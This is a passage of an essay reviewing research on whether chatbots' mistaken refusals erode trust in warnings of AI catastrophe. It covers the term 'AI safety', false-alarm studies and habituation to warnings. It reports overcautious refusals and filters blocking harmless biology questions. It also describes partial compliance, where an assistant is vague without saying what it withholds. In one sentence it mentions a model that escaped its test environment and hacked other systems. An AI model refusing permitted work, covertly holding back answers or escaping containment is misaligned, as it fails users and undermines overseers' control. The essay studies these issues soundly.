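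Every participant in the survey by Zheng and colleagues met four refusals, counting partial compliance as refusal, so there was no group without refusals to compare them with. Adding a question about catastrophe to the survey would therefore not have been enough to show whether refusals weaken trust in warnings about it.

### What explanations and partial help can repair

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal across two studies, one on refusals due to technical limits and one on refusals due to policy. The styles were a brief denial with no reason, a factual refusal, one that diverted the user to something else, and an opinionated one. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

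Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their four kinds of refusal from this work and added partial compliance. They found that redirection did no better than an explanation. An explanation recovered about a fifth of the satisfaction that a direct refusal lost, while partial compliance recovered almost three-fifths. Chatbot Arena visitors had similar preferences. Responses that voiced an ethical reservation but still attempted the task won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, while outright ethical refusals won 4%. Among those refusals, longer ones did better, as did ones that engaged with the subject of the prompt, though by a smaller margin.

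People also ask for explanations unprompted. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examines comments from users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Some wanted no content rules, but many objected mainly to unexplained blocks, rules that kept changing and the lack of any appeal. "Why is this flagged?" is a typical complaint. People who post comments are probably angrier than the average user, but their demand is reasonable.

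Explanations help less when refusals are frequent. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, when a session had two refusals, explaining them raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When a session had four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Even when there were only two refusals and both were explained, average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals.

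The explanations may have lost their effect because they were stock phrases. The system had only two, so anyone who saw four refusals read each one twice. If repetition was the problem, safety classifiers would probably have it too, since they tend to show the same notice every time. A well-written paragraph about biosecurity would be little comfort to a biologist who runs into a filter several times a day, and only fewer wrong refusals would really help.

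Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and doesn't admit to holding anything back. Some of its advantage may come from people not noticing. Participants rated it only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer on the seven-point scale, while they rated a direct refusal 4.18 points less compliant. A user who doesn't notice a refusal has no reason to think worse of safety measures. But a user who later discovers that the assistant was vague on purpose might trust it less than if it had refused openly, though none of these experiments tested this. An assistant can avoid the problem by giving the general answer and stating what it has left out.

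When the experiment took place, developers' training methods also discouraged partial compliance. The nine models Zheng and colleagues tested used it less than other kinds of refusal, and reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training, often ranked it last. Practice may have changed since. When Li and colleagues tested newer models on harmful prompts, 39% of the refusals included substantive but safer help.

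None of these studies tested a fallback. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, which suggests that a fallback would annoy people far less than a refusal does. But these experiments can't show how much the notice that comes with a fallback would matter to someone who still gets an answer.

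## How refusals came to be blamed on "AI safety"

A chatbot's refusal to answer a biology question can discredit warnings of extinction only if people attribute both to the same thing. The most likely link is the phrase "AI safety", which researchers, companies and politicians have used to mean preventing human extinction, stopping criminals from misusing chatbots, making loan decisions fair, keeping chatbots polite and protecting companies from lawsuits.

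The term "AI safety" is so broad that it is easy to blame the wrong people for refusals. In recent public disputes, though, critics have mostly blamed refusals on political bias or corporate timidity, and there is little evidence that ordinary people connect them with warnings of catastrophe.

### How one phrase came to cover so much

The meaning of "AI safety" was widened partly on purpose, according to David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal who worries about extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger writes that people with this worry adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern more respectable, by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. When Krueger became a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, the other research director accepted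 being called an "AI safety" researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher, a label people had popularized because "AI safety" had become so diluted. Others switched to "alignment", the problem of giving an AI system goals that don't conflict with those of its makers or of humanity. Krueger thinks "AI safety" now often means existential safety again, though it still covers much more.

Commercial products added other meanings to "AI safety". According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, ethics specialists warned about biased algorithms in policing, lending and hiring, and companies then gave chatbots "guardrails" against lies and hate speech after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Social media companies already had "trust and safety" departments, which dealt with problems such as pornography and racism. A chatbot's refusal to write a rude joke therefore fits a meaning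 of "safety" that the internet industry used long before it worried about superintelligence.

By 2024 people were arguing about how much the term "AI safety" should cover. Albergotti (2024), in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, objects to using it for both bioweapons and the ethnic mix of generated pictures. Albergotti compares this to asking the American agency for workplace safety to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well, and argues that no single body could do all of that competently and that the contentious subjects would politicize the rest. Albergotti regards current AI as mere automation, so the argument doesn't depend on any fear of extinction.

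The people Albergotti interviewed disagree about who widened the term "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, suspects that researchers on bias did it to suppress work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says safety work always had a broad scope and others are now trying to narrow it. Krueger's account is easier to believe than Yudkowsky's because Krueger is admitting to a tactic of his own side. But it covers only the years around 2015, and companies and governments could have widened the term further for their own reasons. The American AI Safety Institute's mandate, for example, covered nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills.

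### The 2022 essay

The fullest statement of the complaint about refusals is "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage". A user called Yitz posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, on September 23, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Yitz was mainly thinking of image generators, which at the time rejected many innocuous prompts.

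One of Yitz's three arguments is that censorship tends to look bad in hindsight, as with the Hays Code, which once restricted Hollywood films. Another is that filters create an illusion of safety. Yitz argues that hiding a harmful picture doesn't align the model that made it, and that faults may go unrepaired because nobody outside the company sees them. Commenters doubted that many people are fooled, since researchers who study extinction risk already assume that filtering outputs won't solve their problem, and most users see a filter as a patch.

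Yitz argues that when companies present content restrictions as AI safety, people dismiss the whole field, including those who work on extinction risk. Yitz thinks companies mostly want to avoid liability and describe this as protecting the user. But Yitz also blames the safety community, because the public knew OpenAI's safety work largely through its staged release of the language model GPT-2 and its ban on using the image generator DALL-E for photorealistic faces.

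The evidence for this is a handful of tweets, which Yitz found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics" and picked more or less at random. One critic pointed out that each had fewer than 1,000 likes, and claimed to be able to find two opposing tweets for every one in the essay. A defender replied that hostile posts, whatever their merit, are worth watching like a barometer because they help predict how people will act. But nobody had checked whether these tweets predicted anything. The search also skews the sample, because it finds people who already attach their complaint to the words "AI safety" and misses those who blame lawyers, politics or bad software.

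Other commenters thought the essay blamed the wrong cause. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, had been arguing with researchers who study extinction risk since well before these filters. Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher and frequent critic of the safety camp, had far more followers than any of the tweets would reach. If a reader in 2022 thought talk of extinction was foolish, that opinion more likely came from Gebru than from DALL-E's content policy.

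One commenter asked who would understand both kinds of work, dislike content rules, sympathize with the concern about extinction, and still confuse the two. Someone replied that such people are common enough to be a stereotype, but gave no numbers. The first commenter probably assumed too much knowledge, since people who understand neither field are the most likely to confuse them.

Yitz's remedies are more useful than the essay's evidence, though Yitz admits that they rest partly on intuition. Yitz advises companies to restrict less where they ethically can. Where they must restrict, Yitz prefers leaving unwanted material out of the training data to blocking prompts, because users resent a visible block more. One reader found the advice about training data unethical because it would hide censorship from users, and wanted restrictions to be obvious so that users would know about them. That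 objection seems right for a company that needs the public to believe its warnings.

The essay also urges companies to admit when a restriction protects them. Yitz argues that saying "We can't do this because we would get sued" does less harm than suggesting that the company knows what is best for the user. Admitting this is easy, and honest when it is the real reason, but there are often other reasons too. A commenter noted, for example, that a ban on fake photographs of real people also protects the people in the photographs. Chatbots rarely do this, since most of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied gave an ethical reason instead.

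Finally, Yitz wants separate words for separate kinds of safety. Specialists have partly done this. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper that sorts AI research into categories, counts discrimination and loss of privacy as "AI ethics". It reserves "AI safety" for work on risks from highly capable systems, including misuse, loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It notes that this narrower definition now dominates the leading developers' safety frameworks.

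But better vocabulary can only help with refusals that are mislabeled as AI safety. It would separate a refused limerick from warnings of extinction, but it wouldn't help with the protein question, because a filter against biological weapons is part of AI safety even on the narrow definition. Yitz complained that companies used the name of serious safety work for trivial restrictions, but the trivial restriction in 2026 came from serious safety work.

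### Whether politeness and safety share a cause

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, raised the same worry from inside the field in December 2022. He quoted a colleague's concern that companies would use alignment to make their systems extremely inoffensive, and that frustrated users would end up "associating the whole problem of alignment with 'making AI systems inoffensive.'" Casper agreed but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on today's systems.

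A forum commenter gave one reason why chatbot rudeness and help with weapons might belong together. If a developer can't stop a chatbot from being rude because it can't make the chatbot follow any rule reliably, then both problems have the same cause, and rudeness is an early sign of something worse. Another commenter argued similarly that so many people want pornography that they constantly test the restrictions, and each success shows that the barriers would also fail to block access to dangerous knowledge.

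The other person in the argument replied that the remedies differ. A developer can train a separate model to detect and block instructions for chemical weapons, which differs from training a chatbot to avoid offending people. Treating them as one project makes the weapons filter political and drives away people who would otherwise support it. The exchange then became confused because this person took "common cause" to mean a political alliance rather than a single cause with two effects.

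Both points can be true. A shared cause is a good reason for the same researchers to study both failures, but a company can't use it to decide which jokes its chatbot should refuse, or whether to call the refusal safety. The argument also concerns restrictions that fail to block what they should, whereas overcautious refusals come from restrictions that block too much. With Claude Fable 5, the causes of the two kinds of refusal had become largely separate, since the wrongful blocking in biology came mostly from the classifiers rather than the model's own training.

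Some forum users argue that refusals and catastrophic risk are linked by more than the word "safety". Chatbots give the same justification for refusing to write an erotic story and refusing to provide a recipe for a plague, and the companies probably use similar methods to train both refusals. Others reply that the staff who write content rules are mostly not the people who work on catastrophic risk, but concede that safety teams concerned with extinction helped develop the training on human ratings that chatbot makers now use for refusals. So users who blame those researchers when a chatbot refuses to tell a harmless joke are partly right about where the technique came from, but not about who chose to use it that way.

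### Gemini and "woke AI"

Refusals became a national political issue in February 2024, although the most famous part of that episode involved no refusal. Google had just enabled its chatbot Gemini to create pictures of people. MobileSyrup reported that users who asked for Nazi-era German soldiers or the American Founding Fathers got racially diverse ones. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024), and Google paused the feature.

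In his 2024 apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused inoffensive prompts, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The pictures of soldiers and Founding Fathers came from the tuning, and Gemini had answered those requests badly rather than refusing them.

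Overcautious refusals still gave critics part of their case. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* points readers to an earlier story about Gemini refusing to show "pictures, achievements of white people". The unequal treatment angered people, whereas a chatbot that refused to depict anyone would have seemed useless rather than hostile. Critics also blamed politics. Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024), not of worrying too much about catastrophe. Albergotti reports that advocates feared the affair would hurt the wider safety movement, but doesn't indicate that anyone had measured such an effect.

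Musk scorns content restrictions but also publicly warns about AI. Axios describes his campaign to redefine AI safety to mean removing the guardrails that limit what AI can say. His warnings about catastrophe were prominent enough that a research firm used them in test messages in 2026. His example is weak evidence about the wider public, but it shows that a person can despise "woke" refusals and still believe in the danger of an AI catastrophe.

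The American government made a similar distinction. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Its stated grounds include one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures and another that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. The order attributes such refusals to "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The AI Action Plan that the White House published the same day calls for testing the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons.

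### Why the institutes changed their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit was already narrower than the American one, as Nelson had complained. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the institute kept most of what researchers on catastrophic risk mean by it.

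The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation carried out in the name of national security. Neither announcement mentioned chatbots that refuse harmless requests. A dislike of regulation and a wish to look favorable to industry explain the American change well enough, and Britain had reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

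A speech by Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February 2025 comes closest to connecting silly AI behavior with contempt for safety. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black. But the reasons he gave for playing down safety were mainly economic, and his example was again a botched picture rather than a refusal.

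Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests deliberately conflated "AI safety" with wokeness to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and that some safety work was renamed "AI security" as a result. Krueger also thinks early safety work on language models made the conflation easier because so much of it targeted racial and gender bias. Chatbot behavior could plausibly lead to distrust of catastrophe warnings in this way, but the distrust would come from the politics of bias, which a biology filter doesn't involve. Krueger isn't sure how well the tactic worked and doesn't think the confusion has done too much damage to the debate overall.

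### What the public hears in the phrase

Polls suggest that Americans still view the term "AI safety" favorably. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. The figure was 79% among Republicans, which would be surprising if conservatives had come to hear "AI safety" as a name for censorship. But the question paired the phrase with data security, and the survey didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so some may have been thinking only of their bank details. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory "safety and security standards" to every alternative. This also shows that the words are popular, but not what people take them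 to mean.

Yitz also asserts that the vast majority of people don't regard censorship as safety. A survey by FIRE, an American free-speech group, makes that doubtful. In it, 77% of voters thought protecting free speech should be the government's main priority in AI law, while 74% thought protecting people from misinformation mattered more than free speech. At least 51% must have agreed with both. Many people apparently dislike censorship in general but still want protection from particular kinds of content, so they could resent some refusals and approve of others.

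A broad idea of safety may even help the people who warn of catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the most effective script began with jobs, children and privacy and worked up to catastrophe. It persuaded conservatives only after the researchers replaced warnings from Musk and other company heads with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. The focus groups were small and had no comparison script, so they can't show how much the everyday opening contributed. Still, these results count against the assumption that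 linking extinction to lesser harms must make it seem less serious. However, the lesser harms in these messages were things people wanted protection from, whereas an overcautious refusal is a nuisance caused by the protection itself.

None of these surveys asked people what they blame when a chatbot refuses a request. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* gives a hint, since most of its respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart. Such people might blame the whole industry for a refusal, which would help distrust spread. But they are also unlikely to know that the company behind the chatbot employs some of the people who warn about extinction.

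## What repeated false alarms do to the response to later warnings

False alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, but outside the laboratory the effect is smaller and less consistent than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Most of the evidence concerns tornadoes, hurricanes and air raids. In Ukraine, people came to respond less even where the alerts were comparatively accurate, so repetition alone may be enough to weaken the response.

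### A threatened shock

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the founding experiments on false alarms and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and measured their reaction to a second, similar threat. He found that a false alarm weakened both fear and protective behavior. In one version, three warnings in a row led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

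Laboratory conditions favor the cry-wolf effect because the same experimenter gives every warning, the danger is always the same shock, and participants learn within minutes whether it came.

Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused a false alarm. The UCL Warning Research Centre's short review *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that people who understand why an alarm was false usually respond to the next one as readily as before. It also reports that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. Both findings can be true if most people never get an explanation.

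### Tornado warnings

Most of the field evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because so many of them are false. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Nationally, about 75% of warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies between counties, so researchers can check whether people take warnings less seriously where it is higher.

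Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes across the United States from 1986 onward. After accounting for each tornado's strength and how early the warning came, they found that where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. However, the study did not observe whether people ignored warnings, and regions with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

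Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms lowered people's trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to act on a future warning. Tornadoes that struck without a warning also lowered trust. A forecaster who avoids false alarms by warning less often may therefore gain no credibility, and the same may be true of a company that loosens a filter and then lets through something terrible. The future warnings were hypothetical, though, and people don't always act as they say they would in a survey.

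Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, each time within about a month, and asked what they had actually done. For every ten percentage points higher a county's false-alarm ratio was, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

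Most people didn't know that their county had so many false alarms. When interviewers asked how often false alarms happened locally, on a scale from 1 to 10, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. After adjustment for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict people's estimates, and their estimates did not predict whether they took action. People apparently responded to their county's record of false alarms without knowing what it was. This is possible because a habit of ignoring the siren can spread through a town even if nobody counts the false alarms.

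The study's design suggests a more ordinary explanation. All 804 people came from 17 places, so the ratio took at most 17 different values. The ratio also covered the year of the storm itself, so a county that several tornadoes had just hit would have a lower ratio, and its residents would have had a visible tornado to hide from. The analysis adjusted for the number of tornadoes in the county but not for how strong or close they were. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

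Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in a much larger sample. They ran four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. On average, participants guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the actual figure was about 87%. Their guesses did not correlate with the actual ratios. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings their county had received predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten percentage points in the perceived ratio.

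In the surveys, people also reported more relief and gratitude and less fear after a false alarm, while their anger did not change. Most respondents (57.9%) agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38.3% agreed that it would make them second-guess those warnings.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

The studies measured different responses, and these need not change together. Someone can distrust the forecaster and still go down to the basement.

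They also measured different kinds of false alarm. The official count includes warnings for tornadoes that touched down just outside the warned area, which a resident may remember as a lucky escape. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true and 35% a warning with no good basis. Some of the second group thought the forecasters had lied. The Weather Service does not tell the public afterward that a warning was false, or why, so people can take either view.

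People who perceived more false alarms may have been more likely to act because taking shelter made them notice false alarms. Someone who shelters at every warning comes out to find no damage and remembers the false alarm, while someone who sleeps through the siren never learns that it was false. Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought warnings were more accurate were more likely to act. The two results are hard to reconcile unless both answers partly reflect how closely a person follows warnings. However, Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska undergraduates in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

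None of this explains the disagreement about the true ratio. Nor does a small sample, because the effect Trainor and colleagues estimated lies well outside the 95% range that the southeastern surveys allow. Geography may explain some of it. About 30% of the southeastern participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, and most of the others lived in counties where the ratio was almost as high. If response falls as false alarms become common and then levels off, a study in the Southeast would miss the fall. Timing may also matter, since Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning from the past few weeks, while the later surveys were not timed to follow a particular storm.

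The tornado evidence is consistent with false alarms having a modest effect in some places and none in others. False alarms are a small part of why people ignore warnings. Lim and colleagues estimate that false alarms and demographics together explain less than 20% of the variation in who takes action, both in their own study and in that of Trainor and colleagues.

### Hurricanes and icy roads

Trainor and colleagues cite several researchers who found no significant effect of false alarms on later decisions to evacuate, including Dow and Cutter, who studied repeated hurricane evacuation orders in 1998. False alarms ought to do more damage here, because evacuating for a hurricane is far more disruptive than spending an hour in a basement. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that 40% of residents defied mandatory orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although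 officials had warned them of "certain death". Because many people stay anyway, a low evacuation rate after a false alarm proves little without a comparison group.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play a contractor who must decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Each student saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid. Salting cost $1,000 a day in the game, failing to salt before a freeze brought a penalty, and students could win real prize money. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 students took part.

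The students followed and trusted the advice less when it produced more false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports 38 false alarms out of 56 in one group and 29 out of 45 in another, and describes the effect as moderate. A student could hardly have told those ratios (68% and 64%) apart, so the students may have reacted more to the number of false alarms than to the proportion. Lim and colleagues add that lowering the ratio in this experiment did not significantly improve compliance.

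Including the probability of freezing in the forecast was a better remedy, and made students more willing to trust and follow the advice. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments with similar results. They compared the Weather Service's current warning, an outlined area on a map, with five versions that showed probabilities. With the probabilities, people understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more, though color-coding the map caused several misunderstandings.

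Stating a probability helps because it lets people know in advance how often to expect nothing to happen. A forecaster who says a tornado is coming is wrong if none arrives, but if the forecast was a 10% chance, no tornado is the most likely result. People may need the reminder because, as LeClerc explains, they tend to judge rare events less likely when they learn about them through experience than when someone describes the odds, perhaps especially after repeated false alarms.

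Warnings of AI catastrophe sometimes include a number, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Refusal notices could include one too, to show that nearly everyone who sees them has asked something harmless. This would be true of any filter for a rare danger, and including it would keep the notice from sounding like an accusation, though none of these experiments tested such a notice.

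### Air-raid alerts and fatigue

The largest study of repeated alarms, *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023), used location data from 17 million phones to measure how people moved in the minutes after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly when an alert sounded at the start of the war, but by late summer they moved much less.

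The researchers checked several other explanations for the weaker response. If people had started using nearby basements, their phones should have dropped in altitude after an alert, but by the later months this no longer happened. If people had learned to shelter between two interior walls at home, those who were out should still have moved after an alert, but their response faded too.

Van Dijcke and colleagues tested for a cry-wolf effect by splitting the alerts into two groups according to how many recent ones in the same area had been false, meaning that no attack followed. If false alarms were the cause, the response should have fallen less where alerts were more accurate. It fell about equally in both groups, but it fell further where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert, so the researchers attribute the decline to fatigue. Ukrainians also hear about strikes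 in other regions, so a local count may miss some of what they knew about the alerts' accuracy, but the result still favors habituation over distrust.

The researchers estimate that the public's response to the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35% to 45% of the number recorded, and that a further 8% to 15% would have been avoided if the response had stayed as strong as it was in the opening months. Ukraine has had many more alerts since. The Kyiv Independent's *Why some in Ukraine don't seek shelter during air raid alerts* reports more than 40,000 in just over two years, and Frontliner's *Getting used to war* (2026) describes people who now sleep through night attacks or wait a few more minutes before going to the shelter.

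A more serious message could still strengthen the response. On some days the government added a nationwide warning about credible intelligence of a Russian operation, and people responded about 50% more strongly to the local alerts, even though their general response was declining at the time. Those days were national holidays and commemorations with heavy news coverage, so the warning may not explain the whole increase. Even so, people who had tired of the routine siren still listened to the government. This fits poorly with the claim about chatbots, which depends on people who are tired of a routine notice ignoring a graver message from someone else.

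Emergency alerts can lose their effect within a day. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, followed 580,000 phones during the wildfires that killed 137 people around Valparaíso, Chile, in February 2024. Phone connections in the warned areas fell by 80% within 90 minutes of the first alert. The next morning's alert had no visible overall effect, although people in wealthier areas moved again. The fires were real, so the residents had not learned to expect false alarms. They may have been tired of messages, or correctly judged that their own street was no longer in danger.

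### What a rational listener would conclude

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that the villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67% of the alarms had been false. But if a flock is worth ten times the effort of running to save it, the boy should call whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his honest alarms will be false.

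Suppose, then, that a good source's alarms are false 90% of the time and a useless source's are false 99.9% of the time. A listener doesn't know which kind of source is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, each false alarm multiplies the odds that the source is good by

0.90 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90.

Ten false alarms in a row multiply the odds by about 0.35. The table follows a listener who starts out thinking the source is equally likely to be good or useless.

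| False alarms so far | Odds that the source is good | Probability that it is good | Probability that the next alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 47% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

One false alarm about a rare event barely reduces trust in later warnings, but thirty nearly destroy it. A true alarm multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.001, or 100, which is enough to cancel about 44 false alarms.

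People can also lose trust in a source and still act on its warnings. If going without a precaution when the danger is real is 100 times as bad as the inconvenience of taking it, then taking it makes sense whenever the danger is more than 1% likely. This listener should still respond after 22 false alarms in a row, despite being fairly sure by then that the source is useless. That may be one reason studies find an effect on trust more readily than on behavior.

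How much false alarms reduce trust in a source depends heavily on how often the listener expects a good source to be right. Someone who expects a good source to be right half the time will multiply the odds that this source is good by 0.50 after each false alarm. Starting from even odds, ten false alarms bring them down to about 1 in 1,000. The source can prevent this mistake by saying beforehand that the warning has a 10% chance of coming true.

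Real audiences are less patient with false alarms than the people in the model, and someone who issues warnings may have to allow for that. Roulston and Smith changed the usual calculation so that fewer people comply as false alarms become more common, and found that a forecaster can then do more good by warning less readily. If a cautious forecaster warns of 95 out of 100 storms but only half the public obeys, the warnings protect about 48% of people in an average storm. If a less cautious forecaster warns of only 80 storms but 70% of the public obeys, the figure rises to 56%.

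### From sirens to refusals

Nearly all these studies concern repeated warnings of one hazard from one source, and people could see within hours whether the danger had arrived. A wrong refusal resembles that situation only if the next message is another refusal from the same chatbot. In that case, the evidence gives some reason to expect users to stop reading refusal notices, as Ukrainians stopped running when the sirens sounded. Separate experiments test whether people who ignore one kind of notice also ignore another.

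Chatbot users also learn about a filter differently, because they know their own requests are harmless and can judge the filter by how often it stops them. Suppose a careful filter wrongly stops one harmless request in 1,000 and a crude one stops one in 100. Each refusal cuts the odds that the filter is the careful one to about a tenth of what they were, while each ordinary answer raises them by about 0.9%, so it takes roughly 250 answers to offset one refusal. A rational user who is refused less often than roughly once in 250 requests should end up thinking better of the filter. Few users are likely to count ordinary answers in its favor, since those answers give them no reason to think about the filter.

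About a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, and news coverage of the damage renews people's trust in forecasters. Chatbot refusals don't build trust this way, because users never see the dangerous requests that the filter stops. Mistaken refusals also don't bring the relief that people feel after a false tornado warning, when they had feared for their homes and find them still standing. A student who is refused an answer about protein was never afraid and just goes without the answer.

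A different problem with warnings of AI catastrophe is that the outcome takes years to appear. If Hubinger's decade passes safely, a rational listener who took the figure as 10% should multiply the odds that Hubinger is a good judge by about 0.90, the same small reduction as for one false alarm in the table. But many people issue such warnings, with different dates and often without a probability, and a listener who lumps them together may count dozens of failures. People who warn of catastrophe also can't wait for it to happen to regain trust, because by then the trust would come too late to be useful. They have to earn it through smaller predictions that others can check.

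## Whether distrust carries over from trivial notices to serious warnings

Silly refusals could weaken belief in warnings of catastrophe in two ways. The first is habituation, where a user who has clicked away a hundred refusal notices may stop noticing anything that resembles one. The second is inference, which requires the user to pay attention. The user may decide that a company whose filter blocks a question about protein has poor judgment, and trust its judgment less on everything else.

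People stop noticing a notice as they see it repeatedly, though this habituation usually fades after a break. They can also draw a conclusion about a company's judgment from a single case, even someone else's screenshot, and may hold it for as long as they remember the case. Redesigning a notice can restore attention to it but won't change anyone's mind about the company's judgment.

People can also notice a message and still reject it because it irritates them. Research summarized in Indiana University's *fear as a complex emotion* (2025) found that users who felt more irritation than fear at a mobile security notification were more likely to reject its advice. But they rejected the same notification that irritated them, so this was not carry-over from one message to another.

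### Everyday notices and security warnings

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested whether habituation spreads from one kind of computer message to another. They paid 600 Americans to sort pictures of Batman on web pages into cartoons and photographs, with ten seconds for each picture and a bonus that shrank with every mistake. After each picture, a small box showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue". Half of the participants saw a security message in place of the first score box, and the other half saw it after 14 score boxes.

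The security messages imitated four from the Firefox browser, and some looked more like the score box than others. The table gives the approximate share of people who clicked through each message, calculated from the odds that Vance and colleagues report.

| Security message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through, shown first | Clicked through, after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
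| Request to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that can carry viruses | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Offer to save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

People were much more likely to grant the location request after dismissing 14 harmless boxes. The result for the add-on is less certain because it is statistically significant only on a test for change in one direction. There was no carry-over for the other two messages, and Vance and colleagues conclude that visual similarity matters.

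That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Each group had only about 60 people, and so few of them saved the program file that a large increase could have gone undetected. The messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked. After the score boxes, people responded about half a second faster to the offer to save a file. The paper treats this change as no different from zero, but its own figures show that it is statistically significant. Some inattention may therefore have spread even to a message that looked quite different.

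Vance and colleagues also checked whether people were simply tired. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and they dismissed it no faster after 14 score boxes than after none. The researchers acknowledge that participants may still have learned where to click or become absorbed in the task.

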